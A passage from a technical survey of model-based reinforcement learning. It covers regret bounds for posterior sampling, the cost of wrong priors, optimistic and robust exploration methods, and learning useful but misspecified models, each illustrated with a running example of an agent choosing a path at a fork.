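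From this identity, Osband and colleagues derived a bound on expected regret over T steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is of order HS√(AT) for a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. It was one of the first such bounds for an algorithm that did not rely on optimism. In 2017, Osband and Van Roy reduced the factor S to √S, but their proof required an independent prior for each state and action. They conjectured that the true rate was even lower.

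In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Goo and Hong removed the restriction on the prior. The leading term of their regret bound is also of order H√(SAT), but the bound holds for any joint prior, including one under which taking one path changes the agent's beliefs about another. It also allows the dynamics to differ from one step of an episode to the next. For such problems, no algorithm can have a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 states, replacing S with √S makes the bound ten times smaller, so the agent needs a hundredth as many steps to guarantee the same average regret.

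The proof was difficult because the drawn model also determines the values the agent uses to judge its errors. The error in an average is easy to bound when the next-state values are fixed. When they depend on the same random draw as the probabilities, the proof has to cover every list of values at once, which loosens the bound by a factor of √S. Goo and Hong compare both the true and the drawn model with the observed frequencies, each under its own values. The extra factor then applies only to the difference between the two sets of values, which they show is small whenever the model errors and the regret are small.

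A second term of order S²AH² remains, which hardly grows with time but can dominate early on. For a problem the size of RiverSwim, with two actions and episodes of 20 steps, the leading term exceeds it only after about 8,600 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof also assumes that the agent can sample exactly from its posterior and plan exactly, but exact sampling may be difficult with a complicated prior.

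None of these rates improves when the prior is more informative. For models that mix known transition patterns in unknown proportions, *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (Li and Luo, 2024) proves a bound that falls as the prior leaves less uncertainty about those proportions. The proof requires the prior to be correct.

### What Bayesian regret averages over

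All these theorems concern Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret when the true model is itself a random draw from the agent's prior μ:

$$
\text{BayesRegret}(T) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{P^{*} \sim \mu}\bigl[\text{Regret}(T, P^{*})\bigr].
$$

The same μ therefore describes both the agent's beliefs and the process that produced its world. Goo and Hong allow μ to be any prior, as long as it is the same in both roles. They do not show that an agent can start with any beliefs and do well in whatever world it is in.

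A bound on average regret also limits the regret in one fixed world if the prior gives that world a positive probability q. Regret is never negative, so q times the regret in that world cannot exceed the average over all worlds. The regret there is therefore at most BayesRegret/q, as Osband and colleagues show in a slightly more general form. This bound still grows only like √T, so the average loss per step approaches zero. But if q is 1/1,000, the bound on average loss takes a million times as many steps to fall to a given level as it would if q were 1. A continuous prior such as a Beta distribution gives every exact value of p zero probability, so the argument covers only ranges of values, and only on average within each range.

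Osband and Van Roy accept that Bayesian regret bounds are generally weaker than bounds that hold in every world. A designer who wants a strong worst-case guarantee can change the agent's prior instead of its method. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, suggest giving more prior weight to the worlds where regret would be highest, which brings a Bayesian agent closer to a robust one.

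Some evidence also comes from fixed environments. Osband and colleagues ran posterior sampling on RiverSwim with a diffuse prior that was not designed for the task. Over 10,000 steps in 20-step episodes, posterior sampling's total regret averaged about 69, against 1,260 for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with similar guarantees. The gap is large, but the problem is small and the prior ruled out very little.

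### The cost of a wrong prior

Suppose that worlds really come from μ, but the agent uses a different prior ν. Its behaviour depends on ν and on the data, so its expected regret in any particular world P is a fixed number R(P). Russo and Van Roy bound the average of R(P) over the worlds the agent will really face. Multiplying and dividing by the density of ν gives

$$
\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mu}[R(P)] \;=\; \int R(P)\,\frac{\mu(P)}{\nu(P)}\,\nu(P)\,dP \;\le\; \Bigl(\sup_{P} \frac{\mu(P)}{\nu(P)}\Bigr)\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \nu}[R(P)].
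$$

The inequality replaces the ratio with its largest value, which is valid because R(P) is never negative. The last factor is the Bayesian regret of an agent whose prior is correct, so the theorems above apply to it. A wrong prior therefore multiplies the bound by at most the largest ratio of the correct prior's density to the wrong prior's density.

If the values of p at many forks follow Beta(2, 2), which favours the middle of the range, and the agent uses the flat prior, the ratio of the true density to the agent's is at most 1.5, at p = 0.5. The agent's loss is then at most 50 per cent above the bound for a correct prior. If the values are instead uniformly distributed and the agent uses Beta(2, 2), the ratio has no upper limit, because the agent's density falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1 and the true density doesn't. The bound then guarantees nothing, even though Beta(2, 2) is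 a mild prior that a few trips would override, but the agent may still do well.

The ratio is also infinite, or strictly undefined, when ν gives zero probability to a set of models that has positive probability under μ. This happens when an agent considers only values of p from 0.3 to 0.45 but the true value can be 0.8. It also happens for any agent with a continuous prior when μ is a single fixed world. If ν instead gives that world a positive probability q, the ratio is 1/q, as in the fixed-world bound above.

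A more serious weakness for reinforcement learning is that the ratios for independent unknowns multiply. With 100 unknowns, each with a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is about 4 × 10¹⁷. The bound is therefore most useful for problems with few unknowns, or when the prior is wrong about only a few of them.

Other bounds add a penalty to the agent's cost instead of multiplying it. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) considers an agent that plans Bayes-optimally with an estimated prior. Its extra cost over T steps is at most 2CT times the total absolute difference between the true and estimated prior densities, where C is the largest cost of a single step. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for posterior sampling in bandits, a wrong prior raises the average regret per step by at most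 √(AD/2), where D is the relative entropy between the right and wrong priors for each of the A actions. This penalty can be finite when the density ratio is not, but it is small only if the two priors nearly agree. If two unknown paths follow Beta(2, 2) and the agent has flat priors, the penalty is about 0.35 per trip, which is more than the average regret of about 0.26 from always taking the worse path.

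Neither additive penalty shrinks as the agent gains experience. Cai and colleagues argue that this is inherent in the problem, because an action that the prior all but rules out produces no data to correct the prior. Older theorems show that posterior sampling eventually overcomes any prior that gives every model some weight, but they apply to a fixed environment as time grows. For any given length of time, there can still be an environment so improbable under the prior that the agent has not yet learned to act well in it.

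### From a posterior to an uncertainty set

A Bayesian agent can also be cautious. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use the posterior to build the sets over which a robust planner takes its worst case. For each state and action, they draw 1,000 next-state distributions from the posterior, compute the posterior mean, and find the smallest ball around it that contains a fraction 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Dividing δ among all SA pairs ensures that, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains the true distribution for its pair.

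The usual alternative makes no assumption about which models are probable. After n observations of an action, it includes every distribution p whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies p̄ satisfies

$$
\lVert p - \bar{p} \rVert_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} .
$$

The formula has to work for every possible true model, and its 2^S term means that the data needed for each action grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. At the fork, with six successes in ten trips and only one uncertain action, the formula gives a 95 per cent range for p of about 0.13 to 1. A flat prior gives a Bayesian range of about 0.32 to 0.85. If data on similar paths justified the prior Beta(16, 4), the range would be about 0.58 to 0.89, and even a robust planner would go right.

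Petrik and Russell tighten the result further by dropping the requirement that the set probably contains the true model. A set that meets this requirement gives valid bounds for every policy and every list of next-state values at once, but the agent needs a valid bound only for the policy it will use. Their method, RSVF, starts with one list of values and finds the lowest average of those values that is plausible under the posterior. It builds a set whose worst-case average is just that low, plans against the set, and adds the resulting values to its list if the set does not already give a valid bound for them. At the fork, only low values of p can hurt an agent that goes right, and the posterior gives 95 per cent probability to values above 0.35. The set could therefore contain only the number 0.35. Although this set almost certainly excludes the true p, the agent's worst-case value is still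 a valid lower bound with 95 per cent probability.

In a test with one action and five possible next states, the lower bounds from RSVF were too high in about 5 per cent of cases, as intended. Those from the other robust sets were never too high, so they were more cautious than necessary. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, found that RSVF's bounds were almost twice as tight as those from the Bayesian balls in a model of an invasive species, where the prior encoded how populations grow. RSVF may not terminate, in which case the planner can fall back on the Bayesian balls.

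A distribution-free set covers the true model in at least 95 per cent of possible datasets, whatever that model is. A Bayesian set instead contains the true model with 95 per cent probability given the observed data and the prior. If the prior is wrong, the Bayesian set can cover the true model in far fewer than 95 per cent of datasets. For example, with the prior Beta(16, 4) and a true p of 0.45, the range after ten trips would include 0.45 only about one time in ten. Petrik and Russell drew the true models in their single-action tests from the same priors that their methods used, so those tests could not measure this loss of coverage.

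## The case for optimistic exploration

An agent that underestimates the value of the right-hand path at the fork stays on the left, where nothing can correct its estimate. If it overestimates that value instead, it goes right, and its falls into the pit soon lower the estimate. Proponents of optimistic exploration therefore want the agent to favor models that predict more reward. A posterior sampler also acts on such models, but only when it happens to draw one.

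### Certainty equivalence in adaptive control

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that studies how to control a system while learning how it works. Mandl (1974), in *Estimation and control in Markov chains*, analysed a controller that uses certainty equivalence and re-estimates the model as data come in. The usual estimate is the maximum-likelihood model, the candidate that gives the observed data the highest probability.

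Mandl found a condition under which this works, which Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, state as follows. For any two different candidate models P and P′,

$$
P(\cdot \mid s,a) \neq P'(\cdot \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a .
$$

The outcome of every action then helps the agent tell the candidates apart. Its estimate converges to the true model, and its long-run average reward converges to the best achievable. But the condition is very restrictive. The fork violates it, because going left has the same outcome for every value of p. The condition would hold there only if the agent could see from the left-hand path how the right-hand one turns out.

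Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, showed that without Mandl's condition the estimate still converges to some model, and that this model correctly predicts what happens under the policy that is optimal for it. The agent learns how the world responds to the policy it is using (closed-loop identification), but the limiting model can be wrong about any action that the policy avoids.

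### Why the lasting error is pessimistic

In 1982, P. R. Kumar and A. Becker noticed that these lasting errors all lean the same way. Let J\*(P) be the best long-run average reward that any policy can achieve under model P. Let P∞ be the model on which the estimate settles and π∞ the policy that is optimal for it. Then

$$
J^{*}(P_\infty) \;=\; J(\pi_\infty, P_\infty) \;=\; J(\pi_\infty, P^{*}) \;\le\; J^{*}(P^{*}) .
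$$

The first equality holds because π∞ is optimal for P∞. The second follows from closed-loop identification, since the two models agree on everything that happens under π∞. The inequality holds because no policy can do better in the true world than the optimal one. The limiting estimate can therefore understate the best achievable reward but never overstate it.

Suppose the agent at the fork considers only two values of p, 0.3 and 0.8. If p is 0.3 but the agent believes it is 0.8, it goes right, earns far less than it expected, and discovers its mistake. If p is 0.8 but the agent believes it is 0.3, it goes left and earns the 0.5 it expected, so it doesn't discover its mistake.

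That second error is easy to make. When the true value of p is 0.8, a first trip to the right ends in the pit with probability 0.2. A fall has probability 0.7 if p is 0.3 and 0.2 if p is 0.8, so after one fall 0.3 is likelier by 3.5 to 1. A certainty-equivalent agent then goes left and never tries the right again. A success on the first trip favours 0.8 by 8 to 3, but a fall on the next trip reverses this. If the agent begins by trying the right, it gets stuck on the left in about 41 per cent of cases, even though one of its two candidate values is exactly correct.

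### Biasing the estimate towards reward

Kumar and Becker's remedy was to tilt the estimate the other way. Their reward-biased estimate multiplies each model's likelihood by a power of the best reward it promises:

$$
\hat{P}_t \in \arg\max_{P}\;\; J^{*}(P)^{\alpha(t)} \prod_{k<t} P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k) .
$$

The agent then acts optimally for this estimate, as before. The method also allows any increasing function of J\* in place of J\* itself.

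At the fork, the best reward is 0.5 if p is 0.3, because the agent can go left, and 0.8 if p is 0.8. After one fall, the agent compares 0.7 × 0.5^α with 0.2 × 0.8^α. It still chooses p = 0.8 if 1.6^α exceeds 3.5, which happens when α is above about 2.7. It then goes right and collects more data.

No fixed α is always large enough. Each further fall raises the required α by about 2.7, and each success lowers it by about 2.1. With α fixed at 5, falling on the first two trips would leave the agent stuck on the left, which happens with probability 1/25. The bias must therefore keep growing so that the agent eventually returns after any run of bad luck.

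However, α must not grow too fast. If p is really 0.3, each trip to the right raises the required α by about 1.24 on average. If α grows by 2 per trip, it always stays above the required value, so the agent goes right for ever and loses 0.2 per trip. Even if α grew by only 0.5 per trip, the agent would go right about 40 per cent of the time. With α equal to 10 log t, where t is the number of trips so far, the agent goes right about 56 times in the first 1,000 trips and about 111 times in the first million, so these wasted trips become a negligible share of the total.

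Kumar and Becker therefore required α(t) to grow without limit while α(t)/t falls to zero. The slow growth preserves closed-loop identification, so the inequality above still holds. The unlimited growth ensures the reverse, that J\*(P∞) is at least J\*(P\*). The two inequalities together make J\*(P∞) equal to J\*(P\*), so π∞ is an optimal policy for the true world. According to Mete and colleagues, this was the first prior-free method to achieve the best long-run average reward without forced exploration. In forced exploration, the agent tries every action on a schedule, regardless of what it believes.

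The agent ends with the right policy, but not necessarily the right model. If p is 0.3 and the candidates are 0.3 and 0.4, going left is optimal under both, so the bias favours neither. The agent may keep the wrong value forever without losing any reward.

### From long-run averages to regret

A guarantee about long-run averages allows any finite loss along the way. In 1985, T. L. Lai and Herbert Robbins asked how small regret could be. They proposed a different form of optimism, the upper confidence bound, in which the agent acts on the most favourable model still plausible. If the plausible values of p run from 0.3 to 0.9, a robust planner values going right at 0.3 and goes left, while this agent values it at 0.9 and goes right.

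The reward-biased method scores each model by how well it fits the data and how much reward it predicts, rather than drawing a sharp line between plausible and implausible models. *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (Liu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches in bandit problems. For an action tried n times in t rounds, a standard upper confidence bound adds √(2 log t / n) to the action's average reward so far. For normally distributed rewards, the reward-biased method adds α(t)/(2n) instead. At a given t, quadrupling n halves the first bonus and quarters the second. If α(t) is proportional to log t with a large enough constant, the reward-biased method's regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, the best possible rate.

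How large α must be depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions, which the agent does not know. Liu and colleagues show how to estimate the unknown constants during learning for bandits with normal or similarly well-behaved rewards. The problem is harder in Markov decision processes. Mete and colleagues prove a log T bound there too, but α must exceed a threshold that depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies and on the smallest non-zero transition probability. The agent must also know in advance which transitions are impossible.

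In their simulations of three small problems, the method had lower regret than both UCRL2, which uses confidence bounds, and a version of posterior sampling. But they set α to 10 log t, which is below the theorem's threshold for any problem with at least two states and two actions, so the experiments support a less optimistic version of the method than the proof covers. UCRL2 is also a weak baseline, because its loose confidence intervals make it explore far more than necessary. Later versions such as UCRL3 use tighter intervals.

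### Optimistic world models

For decades, the reward-biased method was practical only for small problems, because it requires searching over all candidate models and finding the best policy for each. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to deep reinforcement learning. A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond. Agents such as DreamerV3 and STORM repeatedly act in the real environment and store what happens, train the world model to fit the stored data, and improve their policy on trajectories simulated with the model. This is certainty equivalence on a large scale, so these agents also face the problem of closed-loop identification.

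The new method adds a term to the loss that the world model minimises in training:

$$
\mathcal{L}^{\text{opt}} \;=\; -\,\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \,\log P_\phi(s_{\ell+1} \mid s_\ell, a_\ell) \;-\; \eta \sum_{\ell} H\bigl(P_\phi(\cdot \mid s_\ell, a_\ell)\bigr) .
$$

The sums run over the steps of a simulated trajectory. P_φ is the world model, and the advantage A measures how far the simulated return exceeded the agent's estimate for that state. Minimising the first part makes transitions with better-than-expected results more probable in the model. The second part rewards entropy, H, which measures how spread out the predictions are. This discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on one favourable outcome. The ordinary loss still fits the model to the stored data, so optimism has the most effect where data are scarce.

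The new term credits a model for the reward of the agent's current policy, whereas Kumar and Becker's rule uses the reward of the model's best policy. This difference matters at the fork. If the agent has stopped going right even in simulation, no simulated trip reaches the goal, and the term has no effect on p. The method then depends on the randomness that these agents already build into their choices.

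The main test was Atari100K, a set of 26 video games in which each agent has about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, DreamerV3 averaged 97.5 and its optimistic version 152.7. Almost all of that gain comes from two games, Krull (about 31 points) and Up N Down (about 23). The other 24 games together add fewer than 2 points. The improvement in Up N Down is broad, but the one in Krull comes from a few exceptional results, and Krull's median score fell from 8,955 to 7,215. The optimistic version had a higher mean score than DreamerV3 in 14 games and a lower one in 11, with one tie.

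Games with rare rewards are more informative because the aim is better exploration. In Private Eye, the mean score rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median stayed at 100, and a human scores about 69,600. After 40 million steps in that game, the optimistic version had nearly twice DreamerV3's mean score. In Montezuma's Revenge, which also has rare rewards, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with less experience. STORM gained less overall, from 75.9 to 80.7. Its optimistic version averaged above zero in Freeway, where the other three agents scored zero, but its median was still zero.

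The clearest benefit was in control tasks with sparse rewards. In one task, the agent must swing a two-link arm upright and is rewarded only near the goal. The mean score rose from 8.4 to 34.6 when the agent observed the arm's position directly, and from 14.2 to 38.6 when it worked from images. Both improved scores are still very low on a scale that goes up to 1,000. On most other control tasks, the two versions performed about equally well. On one game, training took 138 minutes instead of 115.

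Mete and colleagues set α to a constant 0.0001 throughout. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, a value of 0.1 ruined performance. Their α weights the reward relative to the average log-likelihood per observation, while Kumar and Becker's weights it relative to the total. A constant α in the newer method therefore corresponds to a bias that grows in proportion to time in Kumar and Becker's, which is too fast for the convergence proof. Mete and colleagues acknowledge that a constant is probably too simple and that nobody has yet analysed whether the gradient-based method converges. The experiments show that mild optimism can help a large agent find rare rewards, but they do not yet show that it reliably frees an agent from a false belief.

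### Optimism inside a robust objective

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) makes an agent optimistic about what it does not know and pessimistic about possible changes in the environment. Here, the next state depends on the agent's action, an adversary's action, and random noise. The adversary represents whatever the designer wants to protect against, such as an icy road under a braking car. The agent does not know how the two actions affect the next state, but it has a model with error bars.

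Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, works in episodes:

1. For each of its own policies, the agent considers the adversary policy that would hurt it most. It scores each pair of policies under the most favourable dynamics within the error bars, and picks the policy with the best resulting score.
2. The algorithm picks the adversary policy that would hurt this choice most under the least favourable dynamics within the error bars.
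3. It runs both policies in the real system, updates the model, and returns the system to its starting state.

The agent explores using optimistic assumptions about the dynamics, but after the last episode it outputs the policy it has found with the highest score under pessimistic assumptions.

Suppose p at the fork could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, and an adversary can lower it by up to 0.1. A planner that is pessimistic about both values going right at 0.2 and stays on the left. RH-UCRL's optimistic score for going right is 0.8, so the agent goes right, learns that p is 0.8, and keeps going right for a guaranteed 0.7. If the adversary could lower p by 0.35, the optimistic score would be 0.55 and the agent would still explore. It would then learn that going right guarantees only 0.45, and settle on the left because the left is worth more.

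Curi and colleagues prove that robust regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes for several standard kinds of model, so the average shortfall in worst-case value goes to zero. The bound contains a factor C^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode and C is a constant above 1 that reflects how sharply the dynamics and policies can vary. If C is 2 and an episode has 20 steps, this factor is about a million, so the bound is of little use for predicting how fast the agent learns in practice.

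A 2021 paper tested the RH-UCRL algorithm on simulated robots. It measured worst-case performance by freezing each trained policy and training a new adversary against it. RH-UCRL generally had the best worst-case returns, and it was the only method that kept an inverted pendulum stable against such an adversary. It trained for 200 episodes, while two earlier robust methods trained for 1,000. In another task, robust methods without deliberate exploration never discovered how to swing a pendulum up.

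The adversary has to explore too. In one variant, the agent was optimistic but the adversary chose what looked worst under the average prediction. On the inverted pendulum, where the adversary controlled the mass, it quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another, so the agent learned to handle only that mass and did badly with others. This is the closed-loop identification problem again, on the adversary's side. Having the adversary explore assumes that the training system lets it act, for instance by changing the road surface during braking trials.

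Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add exploration to a robust planner more directly. Their method, URBE, places a ball of fixed radius around the posterior mean and computes the worst-case value Q of each action over that ball. It also computes w, an upper limit on how much that value varies under the posterior. The uncertainty of later states feeds back into w through a recursion like the Bellman equation, so an action can earn a bonus for leading somewhere unfamiliar. The agent takes the action with the highest

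$$
Q(s,a) + \zeta_a \sqrt{w(s,a)} ,
$$

where ζ is a fresh random draw from a standard normal distribution for each action. Since ζ is negative half the time, this is closer to posterior sampling than to strict optimism.

With a flat prior and a radius of 0.2, an agent at the fork has a mean of 0.5 for p and a worst-case value of 0.3, so a purely robust agent goes left. If √w equals the posterior standard deviation, about 0.29, URBE goes right on roughly one trip in four. As the mean approaches 0.8, the worst-case value approaches 0.6, and the agent no longer needs the bonus to go right.

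DQN-URBE, the version for neural networks, adds the bonus but keeps the uncertainty set fixed. If 0.3 stays in the set, no number of successful trips can raise the worst-case value above 0.3, and the agent drifts back to the left as its bonus shrinks. Exploration cannot correct a set that is too wide, though it can still help the network estimate worst-case values in states it would otherwise not visit.

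The 2019 experiments compared DQN-URBE with an ordinary robust agent and with non-robust agents. In one, a rover had to cross a ten-by-ten grid, with a chance of failure each time it moved towards the goal. That chance was 0.005 in training, but the uncertainty set held 15 values drawn at random between 0 and 1. The robust agent never reached the goal, even at 0.005, while DQN-URBE reached it both at 0.005 and when the chance rose to 0.2. The highest of 15 such draws is typically about 0.94, so the robust agent was responding sensibly to an unreasonably wide set. DQN-URBE succeeded partly because it departed from the objective that this set implies.

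A test with a pole balanced on a cart gives better evidence about learning. Derman and colleagues trained DQN-URBE and an ordinary robust agent until both converged, then lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25. DQN-URBE learned more slowly at first but recovered its performance, while the ordinary robust agent never did. The ordinary agent had also visited a much narrower range of positions and angles.

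Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor had already combined optimism with robustness in 2016 to detect which parts of a problem an adversary controls, but Derman and colleagues considered their method impractical except on small problems. Later work has given the combination stronger support, including Lu and colleagues' 2024 robust algorithm, which explores by acting on optimistic estimates of worst-case value, and Appel and Kosoy's 2025 agent.

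### Where optimism does not help

An optimistic agent can only choose among the models it can consider. The agent whose class contains only values of p from 0.3 to 0.45 goes left even if it assumes the most favourable value, because 0.45 is less than the 0.5 it can get for certain by going left. The reward-biased method also fails because going left is best under every candidate model. Every candidate therefore has the same optimal value of 0.5, and the bias does not favour any of them, however large α becomes.

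By contrast, optimism can overcome a prior that is merely misleading. Suppose the agent considers 0.3 and 0.8 again, but starts with eight imaginary falls into the pit. It needs an α of about 21 to go right. If α is 10 log t, it reaches that value by the ninth trip. The agent is protected as long as it considers the true model, or another model optimistic enough to make it go right.

Curi and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars everywhere, with high probability. Without this assumption, they note, the model's uncertainty no longer provably guides exploration. They mention that designers can recalibrate a neural network's one-step predictions, but recalibration requires data, which the agent lacks for states it has never visited.

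The other limit is that the agent cannot undo some mistakes. Suppose a fall into the pit ends all future reward, the agent has 1,000 trips ahead of it, and it considers two values of p, 0.8 and 1. Going left every time earns 500. If p were 1, going right every time would earn 1,000, so the optimistic agent goes right. If p is actually 0.8, it reaches the goal four times on average before it falls. The fall corrects the agent's model, but the agent can no longer use the correction to earn reward.

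The guarantees do not cover such worlds. Mete and colleagues assume that every state remains reachable from every other, whatever the agent does, and RH-UCRL returns to its starting state after each episode. The Atari games and simulated robots also restart after a failure. The argument for optimism depends mainly on the premise that a mistake made through optimism does little harm and teaches the agent something it can use, and this premise fails where no restart is possible. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead leaves unprecedented risks to its mentor.

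## The case for a useful model rather than a true one

An agent that cannot represent the weather will be wrong about the right-hand path on some days, however much data it has. Some researchers conclude that such an agent should judge a model by the decisions it leads to and tolerate errors that don't affect those decisions. The models in this section can therefore be false, whereas Appel and Kosoy's agent, which also does without an exact model, relies on partial descriptions that have to be true.

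### How a better fit can give a worse policy

Suppose the right-hand path reaches the goal with probability 0.8 in dry weather and 0.2 in wet weather. The agent has a log of 100 trips along this path, 40 of them dry and 60 wet, but from now on it will travel only in dry weather. The log records the weather, but every model in the agent's class ignores it and uses a single probability p of reaching the goal.

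If the outcomes match the probabilities exactly, 32 dry trips and 12 wet trips reach the goal. The maximum-likelihood estimate of p is therefore 0.44, so the agent goes left and earns 0.5 per trip. A model with p at 0.6 fits the log less well, with an average log loss of 0.74 instead of 0.69, but an agent that uses it goes right and earns 0.8 per trip. A million trips with the same mix of weather would still give an estimate of 0.44, so an agent using the best-fitting model would continue to earn 0.3 less per trip.

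Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. According to *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026), experiments in the work that coined the term showed that a model's accuracy can correlate poorly with the resulting control performance.

### Choosing the model by its reward

The most direct remedy is to pick the model whose optimal policy earns the highest return in the real environment. *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) proposed a way to do this from a fixed dataset. The method starts from the maximum-likelihood model and several random ones. For each, it computes the optimal policy, estimates that policy's real return, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the estimate.

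The method estimates the policy's return from the data rather than from the candidate model. It builds an artificial episode out of recorded transitions. At each step, it looks up the policy's action in the current state, finds the recorded transition with the most similar state and action, and moves to the state that followed, never using the same transition twice.

The first test used mountain car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The test added a rock that slowed the car and a second valley with different physics, neither of which the model class could represent. The car lost one point per step, up to 500. With 2,500 episodes of random driving as data, the maximum-likelihood model never got the car to the goal. Removing the data from the irrelevant valley helped only while the rock's effect was very small. With a somewhat larger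 rock, the maximum-likelihood model still scored −500, while the model chosen by reward scored −116 and a planner with the true model scored −107. With a much larger rock, the model chosen by reward fell to −481, while the true model still scored −156. By then, hardly any model in the class led to a good policy, which is a problem no selection rule can fix.

The best evidence comes from a physical system, a thin plate that a motor must keep pointing into a stream of water. The motion of the water is very hard to model, so Joseph and colleagues used the equations for an ordinary pole on a cart, with three adjustable parameters. Their data were about 45 minutes of attempts by controllers that never kept the plate stable for more than a few seconds. With the reward-based model, the plate stayed stable for the full 10 seconds in all ten trials. It stayed stable for an average of 0.8 seconds with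 the maximum-likelihood version of the same model, and 1.1 seconds with a large table of transition probabilities.

With unlimited computation and infinitely dense data, the method is certain to find the best-performing model in the class. With limited data, the guarantee that it does no worse than maximum likelihood holds only on average over possible datasets. It also needs recorded transitions close to those a good policy would make, and a designer has to decide what counts as close.

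### Fitting the model where the policy goes

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still judge a model by its prediction error but change the data on which the agent measures it. System identification is the engineering term for learning a model of a system from observations, and "agnostic" means that the true system need not be in the model class.

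Their algorithm is meant to prevent model exploitation, the problem that MOReL addresses through pessimism. It adapts DAgger, a method for learning to imitate an expert, and repeats four steps:

1. The agent computes a good policy for its current model.
2. It collects a batch of transitions from the real system. About half come from running this policy, and the rest come from a fixed exploration distribution, such as the states and actions of a human expert.
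3. It adds the batch to all the data collected so far.
4. It updates the model with a no-regret learner, a procedure whose average prediction loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Refitting to all the data, with some regularisation, is often enough.

At the end, the agent keeps the best policy from any round. Let π̂ be that policy and π′ any policy we want to compare it with. The guarantee, written here in terms of reward, is

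$$
J(\pi', P^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}, P^{*}) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{plan}} \;+\; c(\pi')\,\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\text{model}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}}\bigr).
$$

R is the range of possible rewards per step, and ε_plan measures how far the planner falls short of the optimum in its own models. ε_model is the average error of the best model in the class on the collected data, measured as the sum of absolute differences between true and predicted probabilities. ε_regret goes to zero as the rounds continue. c(π′) is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often π′ visits the pair and how often the exploration distribution does, so poor coverage amplifies model error.

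If the agent instead fits its model once, the bound also contains a factor c(π̂), which can be arbitrarily large. It depends on the states the learned policy visits, which are not known in advance. Running each new policy and collecting data along its path removes this factor.

The guarantee requires some model in the class to predict the collected data well, and the exploration distribution to cover what a good policy would do. The first requirement is about as strict as the one in MOReL's guarantee, even when c(π′) is 1. At the fork, if the exploration distribution never includes going right, c(π′) is infinite for the policy that goes right. If it includes going right, an agent that considers only values of p from 0.3 to 0.45 still gets no useful guarantee, because its closest model has an error of 0.7, but the agent will see that none of its models fits. According to Ross and Bagnell,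 either the agent finds a good policy, or no model in its class has low error on the data and the designer needs a better class.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. In one task, the helicopter had to hover in strong noise, and some runs added a control delay that the linear models could not represent. They tried three exploration distributions. With each one, the iterative method outperformed a single fit and eventually performed well, whereas the single fit did well with only one of the three in each version of the task. The iterative method eventually outperformed even the expert controller that supplied some of the exploration data. An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which used the expert only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled. The results were similar for a harder manoeuvre, in which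 the helicopter circles a point with its nose facing inwards.

These tests were somewhat favourable because the expert came from a linear approximation to the simulator's true equations. Someone designing a controller for an unknown system would need a human pilot or another source of good trajectories.

A false model may also predict states that never occur in the real environment, and it is unclear what reward the agent should assign to them. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) derives an error bound that accounts for such states and uses it to extend a related algorithm.

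### Weighting errors by their effect on value

A different approach is to change the measure of error itself. Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises a model only for getting the expected value of the next state wrong:

$$
\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s')] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P^{*}(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s')]\Bigr)^{2}.
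$$

Suppose the three next states are again worth 1, 0.5 and 0, but their true probabilities are now 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the expected value is 0.75. A model that gives them probabilities 0.75, 0 and 0.25 is at a total-variation distance of 0.3 from the truth, but it has zero loss because its expected value is also 0.75. A model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is at a distance of only 0.1, but its expected value is 0.65. If a model has zero loss everywhere for a given V, the agent can use it in the Bellman equation for that V without error.

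Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, point out that earlier losses of this kind still average over the logged data, although the agent may visit quite different states. They begin with the error they want to control, the difference between a policy's value under the model and its true value. That difference equals

$$
J(\pi,P) - J(\pi,P^{*}) \;=\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P^{*}}[V(s')]\Bigr],
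$$

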